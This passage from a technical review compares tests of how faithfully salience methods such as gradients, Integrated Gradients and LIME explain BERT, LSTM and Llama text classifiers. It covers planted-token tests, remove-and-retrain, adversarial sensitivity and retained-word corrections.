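The assumption behind the table is doubtful for some methods. A third of the pairs came from versions of the gradient and Integrated Gradients that average the numbers for each token. On BERT, the mean gradient places a planted token about halfway down the ranking on average. If these two versions were no better than random, even a perfect metric would rank them above random only half the time, and its diagnosticity would be $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 \approx 83\%$. The 77% for comprehensiveness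 might then be close to the best possible score.

### When either of two words is enough

Madsen and colleagues use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." to show how removal can fail. Suppose the model gives a 98% probability of a positive label if "great" or "liked" is present, and 50% if both are missing. One method ranks both words at the top. Another ranks "great" first and "liked" last. The tests give:

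| Test | Both words on top | "great" first, "liked" last |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing the top word | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after removing the top two words | 0.48 | 0 |
| Drop after keeping only the top word | 0 | 0 |

This model can make its prediction without "great", but "great" is also enough to produce that prediction on its own. Removing only "great" therefore makes the word look useless, while keeping only "great" makes it seem to explain everything.

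Salience methods divide in the same way. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is missing, and let the output be $a + b - ab$. The slope for $a$ is $1 - b$, and the slope for $b$ is $1 - a$. Both slopes are zero when both words are present, so Grad-L2 and Gradient times Input give each word a score of zero. Leaving out one word at a time also gives each word zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and the Shapley rule give each word one half.

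A planted test could reproduce this case with two invented words, say "zeroa" and "nulla", that always appear together in texts with label 0. If the experimenter counts both as important, a method that scores them at zero fails, and a method that gives each half the credit gets a precision of 1. As with the two-token rules, a model could pass the accuracy check by learning only "zeroa", so the experimenter would have to test each word alone. If each word is enough to produce label 0, the planted test and the single-word removal test still disagree, because they define importance differently. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know about both words, since deleting only "zeroa" from the training data would leave "nulla" as a shortcut.

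### Removing words and retraining

ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids testing a model on unfamiliar texts. The experimenter masks the top-ranked words throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked texts, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on randomly masked texts. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than random masking does.

In the film review, ROAR would mask "great", and the new model would use "liked" instead. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the scores after each round of retraining. Once "great" is gone, "liked" should get a high score and be masked in the next round. They tested this method, called Recursive ROAR, on an artificial problem with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

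Let $p(r)$ be the model's score after masking a share $r$ of the tokens by importance, and $b(r)$ the score after masking the same share at random. The summary measure is the area between the two curves, as a share of the largest area possible:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 [b(r) - p(r)]\,dr}{\int_0^1 [b(r) - b(1)]\,dr}$$

Zero means no better than random. On the two film-review datasets, the percentages were:

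| Method | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | RoBERTa, SST | RoBERTa, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15.7 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Gradient | 7.6 | 3.1 | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Gradient times Input | 28.0 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 35.1 |

Gradient times Input does better than the gradient on the LSTM and worse on the transformer. The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods don't overlap in any column. This is the best independent support for the planted-token results, because the models and datasets are similar but the procedure is entirely different.

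Integrated Gradients is the exception. With a zero baseline, it did no better than Gradient times Input at finding planted tokens in BERT, yet it has the best score in every column here. The cause may be a small difference in the settings. Madsen and colleagues compute gradients with respect to a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every word in the vocabulary and is 1 only for the word in question. Setting this vector to zero removes the word's embedding but leaves the position vector in place. If Bastings and colleagues scaled the whole sum of word and position vectors towards zero, as their results suggest, normalisation would have cancelled most of the change. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to run both versions on one model.

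The rankings also depend on the task. When the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7 on RoBERTa and −13.9 on the LSTM. Attention was the best method for that LSTM, at 36.5.

### What retraining measures

A retrained model's accuracy depends on which words carry information about the label, and these aren't necessarily the words the original model used. If an IMDB classifier relies on ratings such as "7/10", for example, a faithful method highlights the rating. A new model trained with the ratings masked may be almost as accurate because it can use the rest of the review, so ordinary ROAR would give the method a low score. Shortcuts often appear alongside genuine evidence for the same label, so a retraining test can undervalue the methods that find them.

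Masking can also reveal the label. Madsen and colleagues describe a method that highlights "bad" in negative reviews. After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, and the new model can learn that it means a positive label. They call this class leakage, and it can make a method look less faithful than it is, though recomputing the scores in each round reduces this effect.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, analyse a general form of the problem in image classifiers. Let $N$ be the set of all features, $S$ the removed ones and $y$ the label. ROAR expects the remaining features to carry almost no information about the label after the removal:

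$$\tilde I(N \setminus S;\, y) \approx 0$$

This fails if the original model ignored some useful features. It also fails if the method gives signed scores, because the experimenter removes the most positive features first and leaves the strongly negative ones, which can be highly informative to a new model. Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue. When they removed 90% of the features, the gradient, a smoothed gradient and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR.

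They propose keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest. Integrated Gradients then came first on all three of their small datasets, as they had expected from its theory. Citing this result in support of the test is partly circular, because it uses the expected ranking to judge the test. Keeping features can also give a method credit for words the original model ignored. If a method highlighted "great" in a review where the original model used only the rating, a new model could still learn from "great". Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by retraining only the last layer, so the new model has to use the features the old one extracted.

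The sign issue can't explain Madsen and colleagues' results on film reviews, where the signed methods did well. Recomputing the scores each round may have protected these methods, because a leaked word should get a high score in the next round.

### Sensitivity to adversarial examples

Manna and Sett propose a test that compares explanations of two similar texts. They make small edits to a text until the model changes its prediction, for instance by swapping in synonyms, misspelling words, or replacing names and numbers. They argue that the model's reasoning must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. With $\tau$ as a correlation between the two rankings, the score is

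$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

The score is 0 for identical rankings, about 0.5 for unrelated rankings and 1 for reversed rankings. For BERT on SST2 with synonym swaps, Gradient times Input scored 0.66 and the gradient scored 0.17. This order is the opposite of their order on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

This reversal reflects the test more than the methods. Suppose an edit flips the label of "a charming and zeroa fun movie" by replacing "zeroa" with "onea". An unsigned method can correctly rank the planted word first both times and leave the other five words in the same order. Matching the two planted words by position then gives $\tau = 1$ and a score of 0. A signed method also ranks the planted word first both times, but it reverses the order of the other five, because evidence for one label is evidence against the other. Of the 15 pairs of words, 5 keep their order and 10 reverse,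 so $\tau = -\tfrac13$ and the score is 0.67. Both methods have perfect precision on the planted token.

The results on AG News, a collection of news articles, fit this account. The articles fall into more than two topics, so evidence against one topic isn't automatically evidence for another, and signed rankings should reverse less. The signed methods mostly scored lower there than on SST2, and the gradient scored higher.

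Integrated Gradients without the multiplication scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on every model, dataset and type of edit. Random scores would do about as well, at about 0.5, though Manna and Sett describe the method's results as consistently moderate. They present their test as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but the "onea" example shows that a faithful method can fail it.

### Diagnostic properties and hand-built models

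Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, combine a removal test with four other measures:

- **Agreement with people:** whether the top words match those that annotators marked.
- **Confidence:** whether the scores help predict how confident the model is.
- **Consistency across models:** whether models with similar internal activations get similar explanations for the same text.
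- **Consistency across texts:** the same comparison for pairs of texts in one model.

They scaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. On the sentiment of tweets, which are about as long as SST2 sentences, the averages were:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.185 | 0.225 |
| LIME | 0.553 | 0.630 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.696 | 0.704 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.707 | 0.702 |
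| Gradient times Input, L2 norm | 0.754 | 0.693 |
| Gradient times Input, mean | 0.307 | 0.441 |

The last row is equivalent to the usual Gradient times Input, since taking a mean instead of a sum doesn't change the ranking. Its poor result on BERT agrees with the planted-token tests, but its poor result on the LSTM contradicts both those tests and Recursive ROAR. However, only one of the five measures tests faithfulness, and agreement with people measures plausibility, so a method can score poorly on this average without being unfaithful.

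The mean gradient's success is odd, because the method is poor at finding planted tokens in BERT. The success would make sense if the software took absolute values before averaging, as some libraries do by default. The mean would then be the L1 norm divided by a constant, and the L1 and L2 norms behave almost identically on BERT.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tests five salience methods on four LSTMs whose workings are fully known because their weights were set by hand. The LSTMs classify strings of symbols perfectly using simple strategies. Some use counters, and others move between a fixed set of states as they process a string. All five methods gave wrong heatmaps for these models, whereas several methods find a single planted token in a trained LSTM nearly every time.

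The tasks are harder than spotting one word, which probably explains part of the gap. Hand-set weights may also push the LSTM's gates further than training would toward extremes where the gradient vanishes. And knowing how a model works doesn't settle what its heatmap should look like. For example, suppose a network accepts a string if it contains more a's than b's. In "aab", it has to count the "b", but removing the "b" leaves the string accepted, so one experimenter could expect a high score for "b" and another a score of zero or less.

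### Tests on newer language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies another problem with removal tests on large language models. Two existing metrics keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives larger scores keeps more words. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, kept 20. Random scores then beat DeepLIFT on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.087, where higher is better in this version.

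The correction raises all of a text's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Every method now keeps the same expected number of words, and Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

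On SST2, random scores ranked last of nine methods on the corrected sufficiency metric for both Llama and Mistral, but on the corrected comprehensiveness metric they ranked first for one model and second for the other. If random scores beat almost every method, either the metric measures faithfulness poorly on that dataset or almost every method fails. Removing many words from a short sentence may damage it so much that it hardly matters which words are removed.

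Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, the average depends heavily on BoolQ, a question-answering dataset with much larger values than the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would drop from first to fourth on that model.

The gap between the gradient and Gradient times Input nearly disappears in these tests. On SST2 and IMDB, the two differ by at most 0.013 on either metric. This doesn't show that the earlier pattern was wrong, because these tests use different models. They also treat salience scores as probabilities, so any negative scores must first be converted to values between 0 and 1. This conversion may hide the wrong signs that hurt Gradient times Input on BERT.

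### Different definitions or faulty tests?

Some tests would still disagree even if they all worked perfectly, because there is no single correct answer to whether "great" matters when "liked" is enough, or whether "slow" is important to a positive prediction that it weakens. The results for attention may conflict for a similar reason. On IMDB, an LSTM's attention scores about as well as Gradient times Input under Recursive ROAR, but a similar LSTM gave planted articles in beer reviews hardly more attention than chance. Attention could favour words that carry information about the label without identifying the ones a particular model depends on.

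Other disagreements come from the tests themselves. Class leakage and unequal numbers of retained words can change a ranking even when the explanations are equally faithful. Adversarial sensitivity can give a low score to a method that finds the decisive word every time. LIME's lead over the gradient on BERT is harder to classify, because it could come from the sign of LIME's scores, from LIME's similarity to the removal test, or from a real advantage on texts where many words matter a little.

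A model with planted tokens could help separate these causes. Chan and colleagues suggest checking faithfulness metrics on a model simple enough to have a known explanation, such as a linear regression. A similar check on a planted model could use each metric to score two rankings, one with "zeroa" at the top and one with it at the bottom. A metric that often scored the second ranking higher would be unsuitable for finding shortcuts, even if it worked for ordinary words.
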